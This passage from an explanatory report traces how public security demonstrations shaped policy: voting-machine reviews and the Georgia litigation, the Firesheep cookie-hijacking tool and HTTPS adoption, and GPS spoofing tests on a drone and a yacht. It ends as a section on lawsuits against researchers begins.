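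Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, published a similar review that December. It covered ES&S equipment, which California's main review had not, and again found critical flaws in every system. Brunner recommended that the state stop using touchscreens, but the legislature did not require it, and most counties with touchscreens kept them. She required counties to offer a paper ballot to any voter who asked.

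In October 2006, campaigners in the Netherlands, where most voters used Nedap machines, showed that someone with brief access to a machine could take control of it by replacing its memory chips. Part of the demonstration was on national television. The campaigners could also pick up the machine's radio emissions from several metres away. Votes for one party could be detected because the accented letter in its name changed the signal from the display. The government first tried to keep the machines with extra safeguards. In September 2007 an official commission recommended paper ballots, and the government withdrew the rules under which it had approved the machines, returning Dutch voters to paper ballots marked in red pencil.

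Virginia decertified touchscreen voting machines twice. After machines malfunctioned in the November 2014 election, the state's technology agency tested a touchscreen called the WINVote and found that its wireless network had the password "abcde". The state elections board decertified it in April 2015. In July 2017, hackers at the DEF CON conference broke into several models of voting machine, some within hours. The board asked for new tests and in September decertified the state's last paperless touchscreens. A state law already required counties to stop using them by 2020, so the conference brought their removal forward by almost three years.

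| Authority and date | Who could decide | Time to the next major election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2007 | Secretary of state | 6 months | Most touchscreens restricted |
| Ohio, December 2007 | Legislature and county boards | Under 3 months | Most touchscreen counties kept them |
| Netherlands, September 2007 | National government | About 20 months | Return to paper |
| Virginia, April 2015 | State elections board | 8 weeks | One model decertified |
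| Virginia, September 2017 | State elections board | 2 months | All paperless touchscreens decertified |
| Georgia, from March 2023, when a patch was ready | Secretary of state, with money from the legislature | Almost 20 months | No patch installed |

### Georgia keeps its machines

Georgia kept using its Diebold machines for 13 years after the Princeton study. Voters and activists sued in 2017, in a case now called *Curling v. Raffensperger*, and in 2019 federal judge Amy Totenberg ordered the state to stop using the machines by the start of 2020. Georgia had already chosen a replacement, so the order set a firm end date but was not the only reason for the change.

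The new system, from Dominion Voting Systems, uses ballot-marking devices. A voter makes choices on a touchscreen, and the device prints them on a paper ballot in small text and in a QR code. Scanners count only the QR code, which voters cannot read.

The plaintiffs continued their case against the new system, and the court let them test it. Halderman, by then at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks testing it. The most serious flaw they found would let an attacker who had broken into a county's central election computer infect every touchscreen in the county through the files that staff copy to the machines before each election. Halderman (2023) writes that the state's lawyers received the findings in July 2021. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the flaws in June 2022, and federal officials certified Dominion's patched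 software in March 2023. Georgia then said it would not install the patch until after the 2024 presidential election.

After a 17-day trial in early 2024, Totenberg dismissed the lawsuit on 31 March 2025 without deciding who was right about security. According to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting*, she found that the plaintiffs had not proved that the system had stopped them from voting or kept their votes from being counted. They therefore lacked standing, and she could not consider the merits. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the ruling a "resounding vindication" in a statement from the Georgia Secretary of State (2025), which overstates what she decided. Georgia Recorder's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit that challenged Georgia's electronic voting machine system* (2025) reports that she still had substantial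 concerns about the system.

In 2024, Georgia's legislature passed a law to ban QR codes from the official count by 1 July 2026. It failed to find a replacement in time, and in a special session in June 2026 it moved the deadline to 1 January 2028. According to ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026), one Republican lawmaker warned that without the delay, counties might have to count every midterm vote by hand.

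That summer Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, demonstrated a different flaw, which threatens the secrecy of votes but not the count. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Springer started from public records, spent about $20 on AI, and worked out the sequence of almost every vote that people in the counties he studied had cast in person. With one more public record, he matched about 2,200 voters to their ballots. Researchers had reported the flaw in 2022, and Dominion had patched it in 2023.

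*Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (Groves, 2026) reports that Georgia officials had mostly dismissed the secrecy flaw as too complicated to exploit. In July 2026, they told counties to remove some of the data that Springer had used. His demonstration probably prompted this instruction, which was also the easiest response available. Removing the data may block his method, but the software is unchanged.

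### Would the attacks work in a real polling place?

Election officials and manufacturers have made the same objection since the first Leon County tests, when Florida's Department of State said the machines were meant for secure settings and that Sancho had given the testers direct access. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) makes the objection most carefully. Dominion hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess Halderman's findings. MITRE accepted that his attacks were technically valid but judged all six scenarios "operationally infeasible" under normal polling-place procedures. Five would alter only a small number of votes on one device at a time. The sixth could spread widely, but it would require access to Dominion's software and equipment, which MITRE assumed officials would prevent.

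Halderman replied that MITRE had no access to the machines and that its assumption was already false. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let outsiders copy the election software. Skoglund (2022), an expert witness for the plaintiffs, found that the outsiders had also copied the central election server and that the copies reached at least ten people. Two visitors had more than 13 hours with the equipment. A later election director wrote that the county had stored its machines in a room with an unlocked outside door.

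MITRE's argument holds up fairly well for attacks on single machines, because a voter who tampers with one touchscreen risks being caught to change only a few votes. The argument is much weaker for the attack through the central computer, because Coffee County gave outsiders the access that MITRE had ruled out. But nobody is known to have changed a vote there, and an attacker would usually need to compromise several counties to overturn a statewide result.

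The paper ballots provide a second safeguard. If malicious software changed only the QR codes, a hand count of the printed text would reveal it, but Georgia required a rigorous audit of only one contest every two years when Halderman wrote his report. If the software changed the text as well, only voters could notice. In a mock election that Halderman's group ran, about 6% of voters reported the error on their printout. If one candidate led by half a percentage point, switching a quarter of one percent of the ballots would produce a tie. In a polling place with 1,000 voters, that is 2.5 ballots. At a 6% reporting rate, there would be about one complaint for every seven such polling places, and officials could easily attribute these complaints to voters' mistakes.

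### Why the decisions differed

Legal power explains part of the difference. Bowen and the Virginia board could withdraw machines on their own authority. Brunner generally could not, but when the elections board of Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, split evenly over its touchscreens, Ohio law gave her the deciding vote, and the county switched to paper. Power alone was not enough in Georgia, where the secretary of state had the patch and had approved tests of it in several counties but chose to wait.

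The places that acted also had another way to vote available. At least two-thirds of California's voters had used paper in the previous election, Dutch voters could mark paper ballots with pencils, and most of Virginia already had ballot scanners by 2017. The lack of an alternative is a weaker explanation for Georgia keeping its machines than it seems, because Georgians who vote by post already mark paper ballots by hand. Polling places could use the same method if they had stocks of the right ballots and new procedures.

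Money was an obstacle, though a smaller one than officials sometimes suggested. Georgia estimated that having technicians update its machines would cost $15 million and removing QR codes would cost $66 million. The legislature funded neither, but Groves reports that the secretary of state's office did not ask for upgrade money in 2026, so it's hard to blame the legislature alone. Maryland, which had the same Diebold touchscreens, passed a law requiring paper records in 2007 but kept delaying the spending, and voters did not switch to paper until 2016.

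The election calendar can prevent a change in the final weeks, and Georgia's lawyers had a good case that it was too late to change in August 2026, when counties were already preparing ballots. But the calendar does not explain Georgia's delay over the previous three years. Virginia replaced machines in two months, although it did so in only about 20 localities and Georgia has 159 counties. A deadline can also force a decision. California law barred Bowen from withdrawing machines less than six months before an election, and she announced her orders minutes after midnight on the last possible night, according to a Riverside newspaper story reposted by kimalex (2007).

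Party interest, at least in its simple form, is the weakest explanation. Bowen and Brunner were Democrats, but Maryland's Democrats were nearly as slow as Georgia's Republicans. The sides within Georgia don't follow party lines either. The News Courier's *Republicans call for enhanced security of Ga. election equipment, SOS dispels claims* (2023) describes Republicans pressing Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, to act on Halderman's report.

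By October 2026 Louisiana was the only state that still used paperless machines statewide on election day. Researchers' demonstrations helped bring about the shift away from these machines, as did the inability to recount their votes. Officials have been slower to give up ballot-marking devices, perhaps because these produce a paper record. Gibson cites an estimate that about 23% of registered voters live in places that use only these devices for in-person voting. After a 2025 DEF CON demonstration showed how an attacker could manipulate a Georgia machine, the secretary of state's office again cited the physical security of its equipment.

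### Real flaws and false claims of stolen elections

After losing Georgia in 2020, Donald Trump claimed without evidence that the state's voting machines had deleted or switched votes. Recounts and investigations upheld Joe Biden's win. That November, Halderman and other specialists said they knew of no credible evidence that anyone had altered a result by hacking, and Halderman repeated this when the court released his report. He had tested a machine with no data from past elections, so his findings show that attacks were possible but not whether any had occurred.

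The false claims made the real flaws more dangerous. Trump's allies, looking for proof of fraud, hired the technicians who copied the software in Coffee County, and the copies would help anyone who wanted to develop an attack. The claims also gave officials a reason to resist repairs. Law360's *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al* reports that the state argued at the 2024 trial that switching machines would fuel election deniers. Raffensperger had already cited MITRE's review as proof that "voting machines do not flip votes", although MITRE had assumed that Halderman's attacks could flip votes and disputed only whether anyone could carry them out in a real election.

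Less than two weeks before early voting began in October 2026, the director of Georgia's Republican-controlled State Election Board asked the Trump administration to require security upgrades before the midterms and to set a six-month deadline for ending QR-code counting. Security researchers had wanted much the same changes for years. The board's only Democrat called the request a bad-faith attempt to prepare a challenge to results Republicans might not like (Groves, 2026, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*). The secretary of state's office accused the board of trying to cause chaos, and election officials said it was too late to make the changes.

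## Firesheep and the measured spread of encrypted web connections

On 24 October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Anyone who ran it in a café could take over other customers' Facebook or Twitter accounts with a double-click. The remedy was for websites to encrypt the whole visit. Browsers can count encrypted connections, so the spread of this remedy is easier to measure than the repair of cars or power stations. Hotmail, Facebook and Twitter all offered full encryption within five months of Firesheep's release. By 2020, at least 95% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser were encrypted, though several other causes had also contributed to the increase by then.

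### How a stolen cookie opens an account

A web server recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a short piece of text containing an identifier that is hard to guess. The server sends the cookie to the browser after checking the user's password. The browser returns it with every later request, and the server treats whoever sends it as that user.

In 2010 most large sites encrypted the login but nothing after it. In the blog post that launched the tool, Codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), Butler wrote that cookies on an open wireless network are "basically shouted through the air". Anyone in range with a laptop can copy an unencrypted cookie and send it to the site as their own. This doesn't reveal the password, but it lets them do almost anything the account's owner can.

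Users could do little about this. Codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later*, by Butler and the security consultant Ian Gallagher, lists Twitter, Amazon and Hotmail among the services that still accepted a stolen cookie after its owner had logged out. Avoiding Facebook did not help either, because any page with a "Like" button made the browser send the user's Facebook cookie to Facebook. A password on the Wi-Fi network only added one more step for the attacker.

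HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's HTTP protocol, prevents others on the network from reading anything that passes between browser and server, including the login cookie. The site must also mark that cookie "secure" so that the browser never sends it over an unencrypted connection. Otherwise, someone who types an address without "https://" exposes the cookie in the first request, before the site can redirect the browser to HTTPS. Butler and Gallagher found this mistake at Dropbox, which encrypted everything else.

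### What Firesheep added

People had talked about the attack, cookie hijacking, since at least 2003, according to Dave Marcus, a research director at McAfee quoted in Krebs on Security (2010). Butler and Gallagher list tools from 2007, 2008 and 2009 that did the same, and write that very little changed after each of them. That is slightly too harsh, since Gmail began to offer full encryption in July 2008, but most large sites did ignore the earlier tools.

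Those tools mainly reached people with technical skill. Firesheep showed the names and photographs of exposed users in a sidebar, and an attacker could log in as one of them with a double-click. People downloaded it more than 129,000 times in just over a day. By 9 December the total was 919,997, according to *Firesheep* (Butler and Gallagher, 2010), the slides from a talk in Seattle. That averages about 20,000 a day, but these are downloads rather than attackers, and many people may only have tested their own accounts.

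This series of tools comes close to a controlled comparison, because the flaw stayed the same while ease of use and publicity rose sharply. But encryption also seemed to become less demanding in 2010. Companies had long objected that it would slow their servers. Shortly before Firesheep's release that year, Google published figures from Gmail that removed this objection, which had been their strongest. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft promises fix to Hotmail security this month* (2010) quotes Google's findings that full encryption had required no additional machines and took less than 1% of the processor load on its front-line servers.

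### From an option to the default

The table shows when four services first let users encrypt a whole visit and when they turned this on for everyone.

| Service | Option | Default for everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 | 18 months |
| Hotmail | 9 November 2010 | After February 2011, exact date unclear | Unknown |
| Facebook | 26 January 2011 | 31 July 2013 | 30 months |
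| Twitter | 15 March 2011 | 13 February 2012 | 11 months |

Gmail turned on HTTPS by default nine months before Firesheep. In June 2009, 37 academics had written to Google to ask for this, according to Silicon Republic's *Gmail goes HTTPS by default* (2010). Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, explained that Google had been cautious because encryption can make mail slower. Prince (2010), in *Google Gmail Switches HTTPS to Always On by Default*, noted that the change also followed news that attackers had tried to get into the accounts of Chinese human rights activists. So one large service adopted encryption by default without Firesheep, and its rivals might have followed in time.

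Microsoft's response was the fastest but is the weakest evidence that Firesheep had an effect. eWeek's *Microsoft Deepens Hotmail HTTPS Encryption for Security* reported that Hotmail users got the option of always-on HTTPS 16 days after Firesheep appeared. But Prince (2010) had already described the company's plans for this in May, in *New Microsoft Hotmail*, so Firesheep can at most have affected the release date. In February 2011, Netresec's *Webmail Information Leakage* found that Hotmail still encrypted only the login unless the user changed a setting.

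Facebook is a better case. Soon after Firesheep's release, a spokesman told Adweek (*Firesheep Exposes Flaw In Facebook Log-In Security*) that the company had been testing encryption and hoped to offer it "in the coming months". It did so three months later, and SC Magazine's *Facebook introduces secure browsing feature* says Firesheep spurred the move. But in between, around Christmas 2010, Facebook's security chief noticed strange activity in Tunisia, which Gizmodo's *How a Country Tried to Steal Its Citizens’ Facebook Passwords* describes as a mass theft of passwords during the unrest there. Facebook reportedly used the new encryption feature in its response (Prince 2011, *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*). The company had stated its plan before the attack, so the attack cannot have started the work, though it may have hurried the launch.

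When Twitter (2011) announced its HTTPS option, it recommended the setting for unsecured Wi-Fi, where someone might be eavesdropping, the danger that Firesheep had made famous. Twitter was also under pressure from Senator Charles Schumer, who had written to Twitter, Yahoo and Amazon early that year to ask them to speed up encryption. EPIC's *Twitter Adopts Privacy Enhancing Technique, Defaults to HTTPS* (2011) attributes Twitter's later switch to HTTPS by default to break-ins at the company and the resulting settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. EPIC, a privacy group, had urged the commission to consider HTTPS by default, so it had some reason to favor that explanation.

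Twitter began making HTTPS the default in August 2011 and finished the following February, according to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users* (2012). Facebook took much longer, partly for technical reasons. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) explains that outside developers had to convert the games and other applications that ran inside its pages, and that the company gave them 150 days to do so. Encryption also added a delay, because setting up an encrypted connection can take two extra round trips between browser and server. Google's figures on processor load had not included this delay. It was about 40 milliseconds for a user in Vancouver, whose round trip to Facebook's data centre in Oregon took 20 milliseconds, but could reach 600 for a user in Jakarta, whose connection was already slow. Facebook reduced the delay by putting servers closer to users and reusing earlier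 connections.

Facebook's opt-in figures also show how little publicity can do by itself. *Protecting Your Website with Always On SSL*, a 2012 industry paper from the Online Trust Alliance, reports that a little over 19% of active users had turned encryption on by early 2012. The share reached about 35% by the third quarter, almost two years after Firesheep, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook switches on secure browsing for all users*. Facebook began turning encryption on for the rest in November. About nine months later, at the end of July 2013, encryption covered virtually all traffic to the main site and 80% of traffic to the mobile site, where some phones could not support it.

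The Online Trust Alliance called Firesheep a "clarion call" for website operators. Staff from Facebook, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Twitter contributed to its paper, so this is fairly close to the companies' own view. But contributors also included DigiCert and Symantec, which sold the certificates that encrypted sites need. Firesheep probably explains part of why Facebook and Twitter offered encryption when they did. The evidence that it led to encryption by default is weaker. Before Firesheep, Gmail took 18 months to go from optional to default encryption, and Facebook later took 30 months to make the same change.

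### Should Butler have released it?

Butler gave the public a working attack while almost every site it targeted was still vulnerable. The day after the release, Fratto (2010) wrote in *Releasing Firesheep* that he had downloaded the tool, installed it and hijacked his wife's Facebook session in three minutes. He said the intention was right but the action was wrong. The Harvard Crimson's *A Woolly Decision* (2010) called the release "ill-conceived" because it let inexperienced hackers take over accounts. The people at risk were ordinary users, who had not chosen the sites' security and could not fix it.

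Butler replied in *Firesheep, a week later* (Codebutler) that similar tools had existed for years, so Facebook and Twitter could not claim ignorance. He said they had knowingly put privacy second, and he thought critics should ask whether that decision was ethical. He rejected the idea that a tool turns innocent people evil. He also objected when Microsoft's anti-virus software began flagging Firesheep as a threat, and suggested that it would be better to block the insecure websites.

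Butler was right that coordinated disclosure would have achieved little here. A private report would have given the companies no new information, and a 90-day deadline would have been too short for Facebook to protect everyone. But his comparison with the earlier tools is also evidence against releasing Firesheep. He and Gallagher wrote that mostly "tech-savy people, hackers and geeks" had used those tools, and that Firesheep reached a much wider audience because it was simpler. That simplicity also let many more people carry out the attack. Within a week, according to Codebutler, another developer had released a program that automatically hijacked any Twitter account it found and posted a warning in the owner's name.

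Butler could have released a version that displayed the exposed names and photographs but left out the double-click login. That version would have shown users most of the danger with less potential for abuse, though the companies might have found it easier to dismiss. Whether the full version did more good than harm depends partly on how many strangers' accounts people hijacked with it, which download counts don't measure.

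### The rest of the web

Butler proposed measuring Firesheep's success by the number of sites that adopted proper security, until the tool "no longer works at all". By that measure, it was close to complete success by 2020. Between 95% and 99% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS by then, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*, and progress then levelled off.

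But this figure counts visits, not sites. If a service that receives a tenth of all visits starts encrypting them, the figure rises by ten percentage points. It can therefore be high even if many rarely visited sites remain unencrypted.

Four later developments also encouraged encryption. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, began to reveal how governments collected internet traffic in bulk, which made eavesdropping a concern well beyond café Wi-Fi. In August 2014 Google said it would rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opened to the public in December 2015 and gave away certificates that many site owners had previously had to buy. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

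None of these four developments can have started the change at Twitter or Facebook. Twitter had finished before any of them occurred. Facebook finished about eight weeks after the first Snowden reports, but it had begun switching users seven months before those reports. Lidzborski (2014) announced in March 2014 that Gmail would always use HTTPS. The disclosures could have influenced that step, but Gmail had already been encrypting connections by default for four years.

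The dates are much less useful for explaining HTTPS adoption by smaller sites, because the 2020 figure came after Firesheep and all four later developments, which overlapped. Even a monthly graph of HTTPS use could not show how much each contributed. It could show whether growth sped up after a particular date, but some of that growth might have come from an earlier cause that took years to have its full effect. Free certificates probably mattered more to a small business than Firesheep did, because they removed a cost and Firesheep never targeted its website.

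Firesheep recognised only the sites on a built-in list, so a researcher could check whether those sites adopted encryption sooner than similar ones that Butler had left out. Even then, Butler may have picked sites that were already under pressure to encrypt because they were popular. An effect is most plausible at the large services on his list, which also account for a large number of visits.

Chrome's newest default addresses the sites that remain unencrypted. Since 2022, users had been able to turn on a setting that warns them before the browser opens such a site. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google would turn it on for everyone a year later. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Google had done so, after first enabling it for people who used Chrome's enhanced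 protection. This is a milder version of what Butler had suggested to Microsoft 16 years earlier, since users can still choose to continue. Once they do, Chrome does not keep repeating the warning for that site, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026). Google's plan initially exempted private addresses, such as those on a company's internal network, according to PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026*.

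## GPS spoofing demonstrations that changed little policy

In June 2012, engineers from the University of Texas at Austin made a hovering drone dive towards the New Mexico desert by sending it false GPS signals. A year later they used a similar method to lead a 65-metre yacht off course. Congress held a hearing within weeks of the drone test, but the main federal measure that followed, an executive order in 2020, imposed no duty on receiver manufacturers. By then ships were reporting false positions at sea, and large numbers of airliners soon did too. Owners of GPS receivers can't change what the satellites broadcast, whereas websites can encrypt their own connections, as Facebook and Twitter did after Firesheep.

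### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and the details of its orbit. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. An error of a millionth of a second changes the distance by about 300 metres, and ordinary receivers have cheap clocks. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as an unknown, along with the three coordinates of its position. For each satellite it has one equation:

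measured distance = true distance to the satellite + (speed of light × clock error)

Four unknowns require four equations, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

If a spoofer delayed every signal by the same amount, the receiver would treat the delay as a clock error and compute the same position. To shift the position, a spoofer has to change the delays relative to one another, using a whole set of forged signals consistent with one false location. Because these signals are consistent with one another, they also defeat a standard safeguard, the software in the drone's receiver that discarded any satellite inconsistent with the others.

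Civil GPS signals can be forged because they follow a published format that anyone can copy, unlike the military signals, which are encrypted. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland* (2013), Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas team, compared civil signals to Monopoly money because they have a detailed structure but no protection against counterfeiting. They are also extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a forger needs little power to overpower them.

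Jamming is a cruder attack than spoofing. A jammer fills the frequency with noise until the receiver loses its position, which normally sets off an alarm. A spoofed receiver keeps giving a position, but the wrong one. Humphreys said a sophisticated spoofer was orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer.

### The drone and the yacht

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) invited the Texas team to White Sands Missile Range for the drone test, which GPS World dates to 19 June 2012. The target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000, 13-pound (approximately) helicopter drone of a type used by police. The spoofer stood on a hilltop 0.62 kilometres away and contained $1,000 to $2,000 worth of parts.

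The drone was hovering at 50 feet when the team sent false GPS signals that matched the real ones and then overpowered them. The false signals showed the drone drifting upwards, so its autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot took over about 10 feet from the ground. The drone's operator was in contact with it throughout and saw nothing wrong on the instruments.

Humphreys qualified the result, saying that a drone is easier to capture than to control. For a smooth takeover, the attacker must also know the drone's position to within a few metres, which in practice means tracking it with radar or a laser. An unnamed expert told Inside GNSS, a trade magazine, that the result would be very hard to repeat in the real world (*Homeland Security Under Pressure to Take a Greater Role in GPS Anti-Spoofing*).

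The team tested a subtler danger in June 2013, when it was invited aboard the White Rose of Drachs, an $80 million yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, two graduate students on the upper deck pointed a briefcase-sized spoofer at the ship's GPS antennas, according to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). The bridge chart began to show the yacht drifting sideways, as if in a current. The captain steered to correct the drift, and each correction took the yacht further from its real course. Humphreys said everyone aboard could feel the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line.

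In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys report that the false drift began at half a metre per second, enough to put a ship 200 metres off course in under seven minutes. The team then raised the rate to two metres per second and, when the drift reached 700 metres, let the yacht continue on a parallel track. Afterwards they ran the yacht's records through a detector they had designed, which compared GPS with the compass and the ship's speed. The detector missed the slow stage completely but usually caught the fast one. They calculated that in a channel with 200 metres to spare on each side, the worst kind of slow attack would get past the detector about 90% of the time.

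The conditions helped the attackers. The transmitter was on the target ship, which was too far from the coast to check its position by radar, and the instrument that measures speed through the water was broken. Even so, the authors doubted that any detector using a ship's usual instruments would catch a slow attack in time.

They compared the risk to an accident in 1995, when the cable to the GPS antenna of a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, came loose. The navigation system then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, the crew didn't notice, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket after drifting 31 kilometres off course. The grounding led to clearer warnings when bridge equipment loses GPS, and a second receiver became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the signal never disappears and the second receiver accepts the same false position as the first.

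### The response in Washington

The government already had warnings. In 2001 a Department of Transportation study described the spoofing threat and recommended research into defences. By 2002 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had shown that an ordinary signal simulator, made for testing receivers, could deceive one. Yet in 2010 the Coast Guard abandoned Loran-C, a ground-based radio system that was the only widespread backup to GPS at sea, and in 2012 Humphreys told Congress that he knew of no receiver on sale with a dedicated defence.

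At the hearing on 19 July 2012, Humphreys said that civil drones over 18 pounds should have navigation that could resist or detect spoofing, and that GPS equipment with a significant role in critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, should be able to do the same. He also asked that DHS pay for a digital signature on a civil GPS signal, so that receivers could tell real signals from forgeries.

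DHS declined to testify. Although it had hosted the test, its officials had told the subcommittee's staff that domestic drones were not part of the department's mission. The chairman, Michael McCaul, called the department's lack of attention "incomprehensible" and said he intended the committee to fix the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was writing rules for drones, but Humphreys thought its expertise lay in preventing accidents rather than attacks. He told EE Times that the hearing had been his "best shot" at persuading lawmakers to fix the signal at its source (*Expert, lawmakers at odds over GPS security*, 2012).

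President Trump signed the order *Strengthening National Resilience Through Responsible Use of Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Services* seven and a half years later, on 12 February 2020. It required the Commerce Department to write guidance, called profiles, on using satellite navigation safely and detecting interference. It also required DHS to plan tests of critical infrastructure and agencies to draft security terms for federal contracts. Those terms could affect receiver makers that wanted government business, but other makers could go on selling the same products, and the order set no equipment rule for aircraft or ships. The order is also weak evidence that the demonstrations influenced policy, even slowly, because real interference had given the government a separate reason to act.

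In September 2026, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* reported that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had still not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them. The agency also could not detect all such interference as it happened. According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, FAA officials blamed their budget for this gap, which meant the agency could investigate incidents only after someone reported them.

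### From tests to shipping lanes and air routes

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote up the yacht test, they knew of no confirmed malicious spoofing attack. In June 2017, ships in the Black Sea near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported that their receivers placed them at an airport. Several ships' receivers showed the same false position at once, which pointed to spoofing rather than a faulty receiver.

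The numbers since then are much larger, though they don't all measure the same thing. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. One transmitter can affect every aircraft that passes, so a count of flights can be far higher than a count of incidents.

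Researchers at Georgia Tech studied 367,000 ships and found 22 spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, presents the study alongside the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia near Jeddah in May 2025. It also reports growing concern among marine insurers (*Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up*). *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a case outside a war zone, in which interference affected seven ships approaching Long Beach on one night in January 2026. Goward runs RNTF, so these three accounts are not independent.

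Some of the most serious cases involve jamming, which the Texas tests did not demonstrate. In May 2026 a medical plane crashed into a mountain in New Mexico, killing four people, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that pilots had received a warning about the jamming and that investigators had not yet determined the cause of the crash. Experts said the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. The clearest American example of spoofing is from 2022, when, according to GAO, false signals around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots there used ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead.

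### Signatures on Galileo's signals

Europe has gone further than the United States did after the hearing. Its Galileo satellites now broadcast a digital signature with their open navigation data, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication that became operational in July 2025. Humphreys had compared this kind of signature to the watermark in a $20 bill, which people can check or ignore. Old receivers still work without checking the signature, but they get no protection from it.

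Far fewer receivers authenticate Galileo's signals than can use them, because a receiver needs suitable software and a trusted key, and the manufacturer has to switch the check on. European law does require the newest tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, to support authentication. Regulators can therefore mandate it for specific equipment once the signals carry a signature.

A signature on the navigation data proves that the data came from the satellite, but an attacker may still be able to record the whole signal and rebroadcast it late. Checking signatures is also slow for aviation, which needs a warning within two seconds. Humphreys estimated that a GPS receiver working alone might wait up to five minutes between checks on any one satellite, or about 30 seconds between checks across all satellites if ten are in view.

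### Why so little changed

No manufacturer had made an obvious mistake. Receivers accepted forged signals because they followed the published design, so there was no defective model to name, and no agency had the power to recall receivers in general. The US government owned the signal and could fix it, so the obstacle in Washington was more funding than ability. Humphreys testified that the Defense Department was fairly willing to add a signature but had no money for it and was looking for someone else to pay. He thought DHS should pay, but was not optimistic.

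The long life of the equipment contributed to the lack of policy change but only partly excuses it. The design of the first eight next-generation satellites was already fixed by 2012, which ruled out the strongest kind of signature on them. Satellites already in orbit could have carried a weaker kind, like the one Galileo later adopted. Humphreys expected even the best case to take five years.

Cost better explains why receivers lacked strong defences than why they lacked simple ones. Receivers that compare several frequencies cost several times as much as basic models, and extra antennas add weight and expense. But the spoofed signals at White Sands were at least ten times as powerful as the real ones, and a cheap check on signal strength would have caught them. At least one mass-market receiver already provided a crude version of that measurement. Most products didn't use even rudimentary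 checks, probably because customers weren't asking for them. Long after the yacht test, Humphreys told Communications of the ACM that he still knew of no commercial receiver with a strong defence.

Stock exchanges were an exception. They use GPS to time trades, and Humphreys said in 2012 that the New York Stock Exchange checked GPS time against its own atomic clocks. A spoofer could shift the exchange's time by less than five millionths of a second a day without being detected. Humphreys did not mention any regulator ordering this check. The exchanges stood to lose money from bad timing and could afford the clocks, while someone buying a small drone had much less reason to pay for protection.

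Military users had encrypted signals, so the Department of Defense, which ran GPS, was not exposed to the same attack. This may have made a signature on the civil signal less urgent, though the testimony shows only a shortage of money. Giving civilians military receivers was impractical. Humphreys said they would more than double the price, and the government would have had to distribute secret keys to people it could not supervise.

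With no confirmed attacks, an official with a limited budget could also reasonably have put other dangers first. Humphreys himself told the hearing that he was "not terribly worried at present", because the drone was small and a good spoofer had taken his team years to perfect. Airliners had two pilots, better motion sensors and ground-based navigation to fall back on. But the remedy needed at least five years, so work had to begin well before the attacks did. The case for waiting also depended on who the attacker would be. Humphreys thought that building a spoofer was probably beyond criminals and terrorists without advanced training, but well within the ability of a technically advanced state. The hot spots that GAO lists are in and around conflict areas, including the Middle East and Eastern Europe.

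## Lawsuits, arrests and secrecy requests against demonstrators

The Texas team was invited to spoof a drone and a yacht, but other demonstrators have faced lawsuits, court orders and, in India, arrest. Cisco won an injunction in 2005 against a researcher who had already given his talk. Boston's transit authority stopped three students from giving a talk in 2008, but the details became public anyway. Volkswagen obtained an English court order that delayed a paper about car keys for two years. In December 2026, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause research that might break encryption.

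### The legal tools

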